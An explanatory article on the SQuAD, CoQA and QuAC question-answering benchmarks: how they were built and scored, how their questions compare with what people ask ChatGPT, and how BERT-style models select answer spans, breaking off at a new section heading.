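# SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC: what question-answering benchmarks measure, and why they say little about how useful an assistant is

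## What SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC are and how they are scored

SQuAD (Stanford Question Answering Dataset), CoQA (Conversational Question Answering) and QuAC (Question Answering in Context) are English-language reading comprehension benchmarks. Each is a fixed set of questions about short passages, with stored answers that a program uses to score a system's replies. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, produced almost everything except the passages. Researchers at Stanford released SQuAD in 2016 and an extended version, SQuAD 2.0, in 2018. CoQA, also from Stanford, and QuAC, from a group at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and three universities, came out later in 2018. All of them have public leaderboards, where companies and university groups competed for several years for the top score.

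Every answer in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is an answer span, an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage. The paper opens with a Wikipedia paragraph about the weather, in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The stored answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right clause and notice that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. Two more questions about the same paragraph have the answers "graupel" (a kind of soft hail) and "within a cloud".

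The first example in CoQA is a story about Jessica, who is expecting her family on her eightieth birthday. One person asks another who had a birthday (Jessica), how old she would be (80), whether she planned to have any visitors (yes), how many (three), and who (Annie, Melanie and Josh). The last question is just "Who?", which nobody could answer without the earlier exchanges. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) point out that no span of the story gives the answer "Three", so the person answering had to count the visitors.

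In QuAC (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), the person asking questions, called the student, cannot see the text. The person answering is called the teacher. In the paper's first example, the teacher has the "Origin & History" section of the Wikipedia article on Daffy Duck. The student asks about the character's origin and learns that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The student then asks what he was like in it, and the teacher answers, "Assertive, unrestrained, combative." Asked whether he was the star, the teacher says he was little more than a bit player. The student asks who the star was, and the teacher marks the question as having no answer because the section does not name one. Some turns later, the teacher gives an "official" story about where the duck's lisp came from, and the student asks if there is an unofficial one and learns that there is.

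### How people built the datasets

Before 2016, machine reading tests written by people were small, and the large ones were generated by programs. MCTest, a multiple-choice test about stories, had 2,640 questions. A set based on CNN and Daily Mail articles had 1.4 million, but a program had made them by blanking out a name in a news summary for the system to fill in. Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted a set as large as the generated ones, but with questions written by people.

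SQuAD's passages come from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, as measured by the links between its pages. Removing tables, images and anything shorter than 500 characters left 23,215 paragraphs. Workers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, went through an article paragraph by paragraph. They had about four minutes for each paragraph, in which to write up to five questions and highlight the smallest segment of text that answered each one. Each paragraph appeared under a reminder to avoid its wording and ask hard questions, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

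Four fifths of the articles went into a training set, one tenth into a development set for tuning systems, and one tenth into a test set for the final score. For each question in the development and test sets, new crowd workers saw the paragraph and the question, but not the first worker's answer, and marked the shortest span that answered it. Each of these questions therefore has at least three human reference answers, against which the scoring program compares a system's answer.

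Rajpurkar and colleagues restricted SQuAD's answers to spans of the passage because a program can check a span more easily than free text. They acknowledged that this might rule out the more interpretive questions of a school exam. Everything later built on SQuAD kept the restriction, in whole or in part.

Every question in the 2016 data could be answered from its paragraph, so a system could pick the span that looked most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions, whose answers the passage does not contain, and released the combined set as SQuAD 2.0. One of their examples uses a paragraph on wildlife law that mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph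 never names the treaty, but a system could easily give the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the answer.

For SQuAD 2.0, workers had to write questions that mentioned things in a paragraph but were impossible to answer from it alone. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. Workers saw the existing SQuAD questions for each paragraph so that the new ones would look similar. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because they thought people who gave up early had probably misunderstood the task. When they read 100 of the unanswerable questions from the development set, they found that 93 had no answer. About a third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, as are about half of those in the development and test sets.

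For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues paired two workers to talk about a passage, and both could see the passage and the conversation so far. If the questioner typed a word that appeared in the passage, the interface warned them and asked them to paraphrase. The answerer first highlighted a rationale, the part of the passage that supported the answer. The interface copied the rationale into the answer box, and the answerer edited it into a natural reply. For example, when the question was "How many?", the rationale was the sentences that name Jessica's guests, and the edited answer was "Three". About 78% of the answers have at least one edit, but this includes edits as small as changing a capital letter or adding a punctuation mark.

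CoQA's on-screen instructions told questioners to keep going until their questions covered the full story, to build on earlier questions, and to mix simple questions with tricky ones, yes/no questions, counting and comparison. A questioner who followed them was covering a text they could already see, and did not need the answers. Amazon's terms of service required the researchers to let a worker play both questioner and answerer if no partner arrived within a minute. These one-person conversations make up around 12% of CoQA, all of it in the training data.

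CoQA's passages come from seven kinds of source: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, the forum Reddit, and science articles. Reddit and science appear only in the test set, to show how systems handle material unlike their training data. The dataset has about 127,000 questions in about 8,000 conversations, an average of 15 each. Additional answerers supplied three more reference answers for each development and test question. A question often depends on the exact answer before it, so the conversation would soon stop making sense to a new answerer who had answered differently. Reddy and colleagues therefore made the task a game in which the new answerer gave an answer, saw the original, and then tried to predict the next one. In a pilot, this raised agreement between humans by 5.4 points.

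The student in QuAC saw only the section's heading and the opening paragraph of the article it came from, which was less than the questioners for SQuAD and CoQA saw. Choi and colleagues hid the section's text because they wanted information-seeking questions, asked by someone who does not know the answer and wants it. The teacher could read the section but had to reply with a span of its text no longer than 30 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), which kept teachers from handing over the whole section at once. The teacher also sent signals, called dialog acts, with each span. These marked yes or no answers, showed when the section held no answer, and indicated whether the student should ask a follow-up question. The follow-up signals steered the conversation towards the interesting parts of the section.

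A QuAC dialogue ended after twelve answered questions, when either partner chose to stop, or once the student had asked more than two questions without an answer in the text. Workers earned a fee for each completed turn, which rose as the dialogue went on and averaged about $0.33 a question. The researchers used only articles about people because, in trials, workers needed less background knowledge to ask good questions about them. Their later filtering skewed the selection towards entertainers. The dataset contains 98,407 questions in 13,594 dialogues.

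| | SQuAD (2016) | SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | CoQA (2018) | QuAC (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 107,785 | 53,775 more, all meant to be unanswerable | about 127,000 | 98,407 |
| Texts | paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles | paragraphs from SQuAD | about 8,400 passages of seven kinds | 8,854 sections of Wikipedia articles |
| Can the questioner see the text? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Form of the answer | answer span | answer span, or none | short free text with a rationale | answer span of up to 30 tokens, or none, with signals |
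| Average answer length | about 3 words | | about 3 words | about 15 tokens |
| Share of unanswerable questions | none by design | a third in training, half in testing | about 1% | about 20% |
| Measures | EM, F1 | EM, F1 | F1 | F1, HEQ-Q, HEQ-D |

### From an answer to a score

The measures in the table's last row are all based on comparing words. The official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0, which Naver's *squad v2 official* copies, first puts the system's answer and the reference answer in lower case, then deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. Exact match, or EM, is the share of answers that are then identical to a reference answer. "Gravity." and "the gravity" both match "gravity", but an answer with any other extra word does not.

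F1 gives partial credit. The script treats each answer as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and counts how many words the two bags have in common. Precision is that count divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Recall is the same count divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system answers the question about precipitation with "falls under gravity", and the reference is "gravity". One of the system's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The reference's only word is in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.5, and EM is 0.

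The measure also favors short answers. With a one-word reference, any answer of n words that contains it once gets 2/(n + 1), whatever the other words are. If the reference is "gravity", a correct nine-word explanation that uses the word once gets 0.2, while "Not gravity" gets 0.67. The matching is also literal. In an example on Hugging Face's *SQuAD v2*, a page that documents the scoring script for programmers, the answer "Beyonce" gets zero against the reference "Beyoncé and Bruno Mars" because the name without its accent counts as a different word.

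When a question has several reference answers, the script computes F1 against each one and keeps the highest. For example, if one reference includes an optional phrase and another omits it, a system can match either for full credit. The dataset score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

In SQuAD 2.0, a system can abstain, or indicate that the passage gives no answer, by leaving its reply empty. On an unanswerable question an empty reply gets 1 on both measures and any other reply gets 0, so a system that wrote "the paragraph does not name the treaty" would get the same mark as one that wrongly named the eagle act. On an answerable question an empty reply gets 0. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it passed the threshold that gave the best F1 on the development set.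 A program that always abstained would have reached an F1 of 48.9 on the test set, because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable. The best system in the paper reached 66.3.

CoQA and QuAC both dropped exact match. Reddy and colleagues thought CoQA's free-form answers varied too much for it, and Choi and colleagues found the boundaries of QuAC's longer spans too vague. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Question Answering in Context* reproduces a dialogue about the baseball pitcher Satchel Paige in which the student asks how he did with his new team. Two of the five reference answers are the sentence saying he "threw hard but was wild and awkward". A third gives his wins, losses and strikeouts for 1927, a fourth covers the next two seasons, and the fifth describes a brawl. All five are reasonable, but some share almost no words.

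Researchers calculate a human score by treating one annotator's answer as a system's output and comparing it with the other annotators' answers. The human then has one reference fewer than a system would, which lowers the score because only the best match counts. To correct for this, CoQA and QuAC leave out each reference in turn, take the system's best match among the rest, and average the results. CoQA's test questions have four references and QuAC's have five. Choi and colleagues also excluded questions on which the humans' own F1 was below 40, about a tenth of the total, after a check showed that many of them were of poor quality.

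Average F1 can still mislead when a question has several good answers. A system that happens to copy one of five scattered references gets full marks on that question, well above what a typical human would get, and the surplus can offset bad answers elsewhere. Choi and colleagues introduced the human equivalence score (HEQ) to prevent this. HEQ-Q is the share of questions on which the system's F1 equals or exceeds the human F1, so a surplus on one question can't offset a shortfall on another. HEQ-D is the share of dialogues in which the system reaches the human level on every question.

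A system's HEQ-Q can be much higher than its HEQ-D. The top entry on the leaderboard at QuAC's home page, dated August 2022, has an F1 of 76.3 against a human score of 81.1. It did at least as well as people on 73.6% of questions (HEQ-Q), but it did so on every question in only 17.9% of conversations (HEQ-D).

*Conversational Machine Comprehension* (Gupta, Rawat and Yu, 2020), a review of the field, formally defines the task that conversational datasets set. The system receives a passage P, the conversation so far (Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Aᵢ₋₁) and a new question Qᵢ, and has to predict the answer Aᵢ. In the standard evaluation of both CoQA and QuAC, the earlier answers are the human annotators' rather than the system's own, which is called using the gold history. For example, a system that answers "No" when asked if Jessica expected any visitors loses the mark for that question. But when the next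 question is "How many?", the history it receives gives the previous answer as "Yes", so its mistake doesn't carry over.

Systems are given the gold history, meaning the human answers to earlier questions, because the questions are already recorded and each responds to what a particular person said. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a passage on an election for governor, where the questioner asks who a candidate's opponent is, hears "Ken Cuccinelli", and asks what party he belongs to. Had the answer been "A Republican candidate", which is also correct, the questioner would not have asked the second question. If a system's own answers replaced the gold history, the fixed questions could stop making sense. The drawback of using gold history is that it doesn't test how a system handles the consequences of its own replies.

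### What the authors wanted the datasets for

Rajpurkar and colleagues presented SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, as a means to guide research towards "the end goal of natural language understanding". They compared it with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that had driven progress in image recognition. The SQuAD 2.0 paper aimed to encourage systems that "know what they don't know". It also touched on practical uses, noting in passing that multiple-choice datasets are less suited for training "user-facing systems" because real users rarely supply a list of options.

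*CoQA: A Conversational Question Answering Challenge* goes further in that direction. It begins by observing that people gather information through conversation, and says that machines must be able to answer conversational questions to "assist in information gathering". It attributes the weakness of virtual assistants partly to their inability to build on what a conversation has already established. Stanford NLP's *CoQA* home page states a narrower goal for the challenge, which is to measure whether machines can understand a passage and answer a series of connected questions about it. The paper treats answering such questions as necessary for helping people, but the challenge is meant to measure only whether machines can answer them.

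QuAC is presented as a resource for "modeling, understanding, and participating in information seeking dialog". Its home page gives the most cautious guidance on use of the three datasets, calling QuAC "an academic resource" with "significant limitations" and asking readers to study its documentation before considering it for any practical application.

Systems later did very well on two of the three benchmarks. The top F1 on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard is 93.2, from June 2021, against a human score of 89.5. On CoQA, the best entries, from 2019 and 2020, score 90.7 against a human score of 88.8. What it means to outscore a human on such a measure is a separate question. These results are several years old, and the systems behind them did little besides answer questions of this type, while an assistant is supposed to do more.

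Gupta and colleagues, following an earlier survey, divide the work of conversational systems into question answering, task completion and social chat, and place CoQA and QuAC under question answering. In task completion, the system uses what it learns from the conversation to do something for the user. Goal-directed assistance is broader. It includes both carrying out tasks and giving useful information, and is judged by whether the person achieves their goal.

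Suppose a man has just poured a concrete path and the forecast mentions showers, so he asks an assistant what showers are. SQuAD's paragraph on precipitation describes them as "short, intense periods of rain in scattered locations", and a system that copied those words would get an EM of 1 if they were the reference. The answer would be correct and might even be what he needs. But whether it helped depends on whether the path is still smooth that evening, and a reply telling him to cover the concrete now would get an F1 of 0.

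For a high score on SQuAD, CoQA or QuAC to be good evidence that a system can help people reach their goals, the dataset's questions would have to resemble those people ask an assistant. Replies that share words with a reference answer would have to be correct and helpful. A system that does well when it answers in a human's place in a finished conversation would also have to do well in a conversation of its own. And people who get the right answer would have to be able to act on it.

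## Benchmark questions compared with what people ask assistants

Comparing the questions in SQuAD, CoQA and QuAC with those people ask assistants requires counting the kinds of question in both. The teams that built the datasets each sorted 100 to 200 questions by hand. Yatskar, who had helped to build QuAC, went through several hundred more from each dataset in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018). Counts of what people ask assistants came later, and most concern ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, has published figures on its use since 2025.

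### What the benchmark questions ask for

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues took four questions from each of the 48 articles in the development set, 192 in all, and compared the wording of each question with the text that answered it. In 64.1% the sentence structure differed. For example, the answer to "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is in a sentence that lists the faculty's members. In 33.3% the question used a synonym for something in the passage, such as "called" for "referred to", and in 9.1% the reader needed some knowledge of the world, such as that the European Parliament is a governing body. Only 13.6% needed more than one sentence, including questions where the reader only had to work out who "they" were from the sentence before. A question could fall into several of these groups. In 6.1% the researchers disagreed with the crowdworker's answer or thought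 there was more than one answer.

A program sorted SQuAD's answers by type. Names of people, places and other things made up 32.6%, common noun phrases such as "property damage" 31.8%, and dates and other numbers 19.8%. Whole clauses, the form a reason or explanation would usually take, made up 3.7%. A typical SQuAD question restates one sentence of the paragraph but leaves out a name, number or short phrase, which is the answer.

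CoQA's questions average 5.5 words, about half the 10.1 in SQuAD, because they depend on the earlier conversation. Reddy and colleagues examined a sample of 150 and found that 49.7% contained an explicit reference back, such as "he" or "it". Another 19.8% referred back without any such word, such as "Where?" after a question about when a man will be sworn in. The remaining 30.5% made sense alone. The researchers also gave people 300 questions of one or two words and varied how much of the conversation they could see. People's answers got an F1 of 19.9 with none of it, 79.8 with only the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with the whole conversation. CoQA therefore tests whether a system can follow a conversation, but the system rarely has to look back further than one exchange.

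Reddy and colleagues describe CoQA's answers as free-form, but 66.8% of them match a stretch of the passage word for word, ignoring case and punctuation. Among the non-matching answers in 100 conversations, 78.8% were "yes" or "no", 14.3% were reworded to sound more natural, 5.1% involved counting, and 1.8% chose between options given in the question. More than two thirds of the rewordings added or removed a single word. The researchers welcomed these results because they meant that spans are a fair approximation of natural answers and that word overlap would still work as a measure.

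Yatskar calculated the highest score a system could get on CoQA if it could only copy from the passage. For each question, he used CoQA's scoring script to find the span with the highest F1 against the human answer. He gave full marks when the answer was just "yes", "no" or "unknown", since a system can pick those from a fixed list. The maximum was 97.8 on CoQA and 100 on QuAC. People score 89.8 on CoQA's development set, so a system could match them without putting anything into its own words. The maximum is so high partly because F1 gives partial credit for near matches. In one of Yatskar's examples, a system that copied "foot" would get 0.67 when the human answer is "by foot".

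QuAC's questions are more open. Choi and colleagues took one question from each of 100 dialogues and judged 54% to be non-factoid, meaning that a single name, date or similar fact would not answer them. Examples are "What was her childhood like?" and "Were the peace talks a success?" With a sample of 100, the share in the whole dataset could be anywhere from about 44% to 64%, but even 44% would set QuAC apart from SQuAD, where half the answers are names, dates or numbers. They also found that 86% of the questions depended on context, referring to the subject of the article or to something earlier in the dialogue.

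Another 11% of QuAC's questions were "anything else?" questions, such as "What else did he research?" Some of these reflect curiosity, but students also asked them when they could not think of anything more specific to ask. In a dialogue about the invasion of Gaelic Ireland, the student asks whether invasions were common, gets no answer, and asks whether the article has any other interesting aspects. The teacher answers with something about a pope. Two more questions go unanswered, and the dialogue ends.

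### Questions that have no answer

Assistants often get questions that the text they are given cannot answer, and two of the benchmarks include many such questions. Yatskar randomly sampled 50 passages from each dataset's development set and sorted the unanswerable questions into five types, plus a group that the text did answer after all.

| Type of unanswerable question | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC | CoQA |
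|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad: nonsense built from names in the passage, or from invented ones | a garbled question about an "infinite hierarchy" | 21.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| False premise: the question contradicts the passage | "When is the correlation positive?", where the passage says it is negative | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Topic error: the question concerns something the passage mentions but is not about | earthquakes in California, in an article on Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% | 0% |
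| Missing information: the passage could well have had the answer, but does not | the record high for January, in an article on extreme temperatures | 16.1% | 71.2% | 60% |
| Content negation: the question asks for the opposite of something in the passage | who did not cause the end of the Holy Roman Empire | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Answerable after all | | 10.9% | 6.8% | 40% |
| Number of questions | | 230 | 73 | 5 |

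Nonsense, false premises and negations make up 58.7% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample, and Yatskar remarks that people would be unlikely to ask some of these questions unless they already knew the passage well. QuAC's students, who could not see the text, asked no false-premise or negation questions, and most of their unanswered questions asked for information the section could easily have included. CoQA provides little evidence, since it had only five examples and two of them had answers. Yatskar did all the labelling himself, and some of the percentages represent very few questions, such as the 5.5% for QuAC, which is four questions.

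In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) studied two datasets whose questions came from people who did not know the answers. Natural Questions consists of anonymized searches that people typed into Google in English, and TyDi QA has questions from native speakers of 11 languages. For both datasets, annotators looked for each answer on a Wikipedia page, and for 50.1% of the questions in Natural Questions they found none.

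Asai and Choi sorted 450 of these failed searches by cause, using only those where every annotator had agreed that the page held no answer. The largest group, 38%, were queries too vague or badly formed to have a single answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which only names a record. Another 25% were simple factual questions whose answers were elsewhere, such as when a season of the television series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. A further 20% needed a longer explanation than any one paragraph gave, such as the difference between two breeds of mountain dog, and 6% needed facts from several places. In 8% the annotators had overlooked an answer.

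Only 3% of the Natural Questions sample rested on a false premise. One person asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did because the studio had delayed the sixth film to 2009. False premises were seven times as common in Yatskar's sample from SQuAD 2.0. The two sets of categories do not line up exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The mix also varies between groups of people who want an answer. Five native speakers sorted 350 TyDi QA questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu, and by far the most common cause was that the answer was on another page (50% to 74%, depending on the language). Between 2% and 14% of the questions were vague. People wrote TyDi QA's questions for the dataset, while Natural Questions contains what people typed into a search box.

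Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, which call for different replies. Asai and Choi found answers to about three quarters of the 119 English factual questions on websites other than Wikipedia, and someone asking one of these would want an assistant to look further. Someone who typed only the name of a record would want the assistant to ask what they wanted to know about it. Asai and Choi recommend that dataset builders ask the annotator a follow-up question in such cases. SQuAD 2.0 rewards an empty reply to any unanswerable question, whatever the reason.

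Asai and Choi also tested how well models could tell that a question had no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, a strong model of the time was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the same way. On Natural Questions, a comparable model was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the same way. A model that saw only the question was right 63.0% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 and 72.7% on Natural Questions. It did better on Natural Questions because the wording of vague or demanding searches often suggests that they have no answer. A system trained on SQuAD 2.0 to abstain would learn to compare a question closely with a short paragraph, which helps with only some of the searches that fail.

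In another experiment, the researchers gave a model called ETC the right paragraph and told it whether an answer existed. Its F1 on short answers to Natural Questions rose from 57.4 to 68.3, compared with 57.5 for a single human annotator. The model could pick the answer out of a paragraph better than one person. Its lower score came from having to find the paragraph among dozens and judge whether the answer was there. SQuAD supplies the paragraph, so a system never has to search for it. Today's models are far more capable than ETC, but the two tests still set them different problems.

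### How the conversations run

CoQA and QuAC both consist of conversations about one text, but people asked questions differently in each. Yatskar sorted 722 follow-up questions from CoQA and 302 from QuAC into five behaviours. The most common in both was asking for more detail about the current topic, at 72.0% of the questions in CoQA and 55.3% in QuAC. Shifts to a new topic made up 21.6% and 35.4%. Returns to an earlier topic were rare (2.9% and 5.6%), as were requests to define a term (0.7% and 3.0%). Together, CoQA's questions covered 63.3% of the sentences in a passage, which fits the instruction to cover the full story, while QuAC's covered 28.4%.

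The fifth behaviour was clarification, which Yatskar defines as the questioner rewording an earlier question. The CoQA sample had no cases and the QuAC sample had about two (0.7%). People often reword a question when the answer did not give them what they wanted, but the benchmarks contain almost no examples of this. Neither format lets the person answering ask what the questioner meant.

The conversations also follow the order of the text, with early questions about the beginning and later ones about the end. Reddy and colleagues found this in CoQA, and Choi and colleagues found it in QuAC, even though the student asking the questions could not see the section. A QuAC dialogue has about seven questions, half as many as a CoQA conversation, and Choi and colleagues discarded dialogues with fewer than three.

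Two studies of specialized assistants suggest that people often send only one message per conversation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in health care, examined the logs of a chatbot for patients. In 956 visits, patients sent 1,192 messages, and 81.5% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), which covers an assistant on a travel booking site, also found a median of one request per session. The median message was 8 characters long and the median reply 1,145, whereas CoQA's answers are on average shorter than its questions. Customers used the travel assistant for open-ended questions about where to go and what to do there, which are hard to turn into keywords.

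Conversations with a general assistant may well be longer than those in these two benchmarks, and at least some of the user's messages depend on context, as CoQA's questions do. The economists who studied ChatGPT for OpenAI had to give their sorting program the messages that came before each one it sorted. In their made-up example, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more", which makes as little sense alone as the "Who?" about Jessica's visitors.

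### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of requests to a general assistant. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nobody read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message, using the ten before it as context, into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They checked the model by comparing its labels with people's on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The sample excludes business accounts, logged-out users, anyone who gave an age under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

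In about 29% of the messages, people asked for what the researchers call Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health and fitness. That share hardly changed over the year. Writing fell from 36% in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help fell to around 5%, and making or analysing images and other media grew to just over 7%. Among the narrower categories, tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, how-to advice 8.5% and computer programming 4.2%. In about two thirds of the writing requests, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text they had supplied.

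Seeking Information is the topic closest to the benchmarks. The researchers distinguish it from Practical Guidance with the example of a runner. If she asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, the answer should be the same for everyone of her age and sex, whereas a training plan should depend on her goals and fitness. An annotator could write a reference answer about the qualifying times and use it for years, but couldn't write one for the training plan without knowing the runner.

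The researchers also sorted the messages by what the person wanted back. Over the whole period, 49% were "asking", where the user wanted information or advice, 40% were "doing", where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were "expressing", where the user made no request. In messages about work, "doing" made up nearly 56%. Only some of the "asking" messages resemble benchmark questions. The researchers' examples include who was president after Lincoln, which would fit in SQuAD with a suitable paragraph, and what to look for when choosing a health plan, which would not.

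OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series with messages sent on individual plans from July 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that this probably understates business and technical use. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which uses the October 2026 release, reports that practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help is down to 4.6%. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that about one message in five now seeks information, roughly level with writing, and that the rise has been smaller than earlier data suggested. The new series starts from a slightly different figure for writing than the 2025 study did, so small differences between the two mean little. Both put practical guidance at between 28% and 29%.

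OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as they are outside it. Outside work, asking remains the largest category. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that the most common use at work in the United States is help with making decisions, at 21.6% of requests.

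Any list of what people ask assistants depends on the assistant and on which of its products the researchers counted. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in which 33% of work-related conversations concerned programming. They attribute the difference from ChatGPT's 4.2% partly to who uses each product and partly to the Claude study counting only conversations that might involve a job. Programmers have also moved to coding tools outside the chat window, which may be why technical help shrank.

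All the ChatGPT figures so far come from OpenAI, which sells it, and outsiders cannot read the messages to check how they were sorted, although the 2025 team released its labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a separate sample. It analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Health was the most common of 28 subjects and the main one in about one conversation in ten. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't, perhaps especially on a subject as private as health.

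### Which requests the benchmarks contain

The table below compares five kinds of request with the contents of the three datasets. The last column gives the closest categories from Chatterji and colleagues, with those categories' share of ChatGPT messages in 2024 and 2025.

| Request | SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | QuAC | Closest category in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact in a supplied text | nearly all questions | nearly all questions | about half of questions | Seeking Information (24%), though without a supplied text |
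| Explain something | rarely, in a copied phrase | some "why" questions, answered in a few words | some questions, answered with a copied span of up to 30 tokens | Tutoring or Teaching (10.2%) |
| Give advice that suits the person | no | no | no | How-To Advice (8.5%) and other Practical Guidance |
| Write or edit a text | no | no | no | Writing (24%) |
| Carry out a task | no | no | no | Computer Programming (4.2%), Multimedia (about 7%) |

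The benchmarks concentrate on the top row. The closest category of ChatGPT use makes up at most about a quarter of messages, and the match is loose because people looking for a fact usually don't have the page that contains it. Questions in the "explain" row can share that label but need very different answers. A CoQA question may ask why some people were leaving, and the stored answer is that they were going to the circus. A student who asks ChatGPT why a correlation isn't proof of a cause wants several sentences, and may then want a simpler explanation.

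The table probably understates how much the benchmarks have in common with real use, for two reasons. First, Chatterji and colleagues have no category for questions about a document the user has pasted in, so their figures don't show how common these are. Such questions may be more common in business accounts, which the study excludes. Second, assistants also have to find answers in text to handle other kinds of requests. When ChatGPT searches the web, it has to find the relevant sentence in the pages it retrieves, which is close to what SQuAD tests. The runner's training plan also depends on the assistant reading the race date correctly.

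A gap in the table also doesn't prove that a high score fails to predict good advice or good writing, because a test can leave out an activity and still predict how well someone will do it. An optician's chart has no road signs on it, but people who can read the bottom line can usually read a sign from further away than people who can't. Perhaps whatever makes a language model better at finding answers in a paragraph also makes it better at writing a cover letter. Sorting questions into types can't settle this, so researchers would need to score many systems on both kinds of task and see whether the rankings agree.

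The answer may also depend on the systems being compared. A program built only for CoQA and a chatbot from 2026 might get the same F1 score, but only the chatbot could write a letter.

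## How the answer-span format shapes what a model does

A program built only for SQuAD or CoQA can't write a letter, however high its F1 score, because the last step of its computation can only select words from the passage. That step is simple enough to work through by hand, and it explains much of what the program can and can't do.

### How a model picks a span

Many later systems copied the design in *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's BERT language model. BERT reads the question and the paragraph as one sequence and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of it. To adapt the model to SQuAD, the researchers added only two vectors, S for starts and E for ends. To get a word's start score, the model multiplies each number in the word's vector by the matching number in S and adds up the results. It gets the end score the same way,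 using E. A span's score is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last word. The model answers with the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start.

Suppose the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the paragraph consists only of the words "water vapor that falls under gravity". With invented scores, the model's view of it might look like this:

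| | water | vapor | that | falls | under | gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| End score | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The span "gravity" starts and ends on the same word and scores 4 + 5 = 9. "Under gravity" scores 2 + 5 = 7. Starting at "gravity" and ending at "vapor" also adds up to 7, but that pair is excluded because its end comes before its start. The model's answer is therefore "gravity".

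Systems often limit the length of the span as well. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes an earlier system, DrQA, whose answers can end at most 15 tokens after they start. An average SQuAD paragraph has 117 words and therefore 6,903 possible spans, or 1,752 with DrQA's limit if each word counts as one token. DrQA has to answer any question about that paragraph with one of those 1,752 spans.

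In training, the model turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In the example, "gravity" gets a probability of 0.74 as the start and 0.85 as the end. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the start and end the annotator marked. The penalty is 0.45 if the annotator marked "gravity" and 2.45 if the annotator marked "under gravity". In the second case, training pushes the model towards the longer phrase, although either would satisfy a person. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of the marked start and end, so it is the same whether the model gives the remaining probability to words next to the marked ones or to words three sentences away.

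According to the *BERT* paper, about 30 minutes of training on one of Google's specialized processors brought the model to an F1 of 91.0 on SQuAD's development set. BERT had already learned a good deal about language from other text, so training on SQuAD only had to teach it to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

DrQA had much less to start from, and it relied heavily on wording shared by the question and the passage. One of its features marked passage words that also appeared in the question, and another picked up near matches such as "car" and "vehicle". Removing either one lowered F1 by 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it from 78.8 to 59.4. A distracting sentence that resembles the question can easily mislead a system that depends so much on similar wording.

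### What a span cannot express

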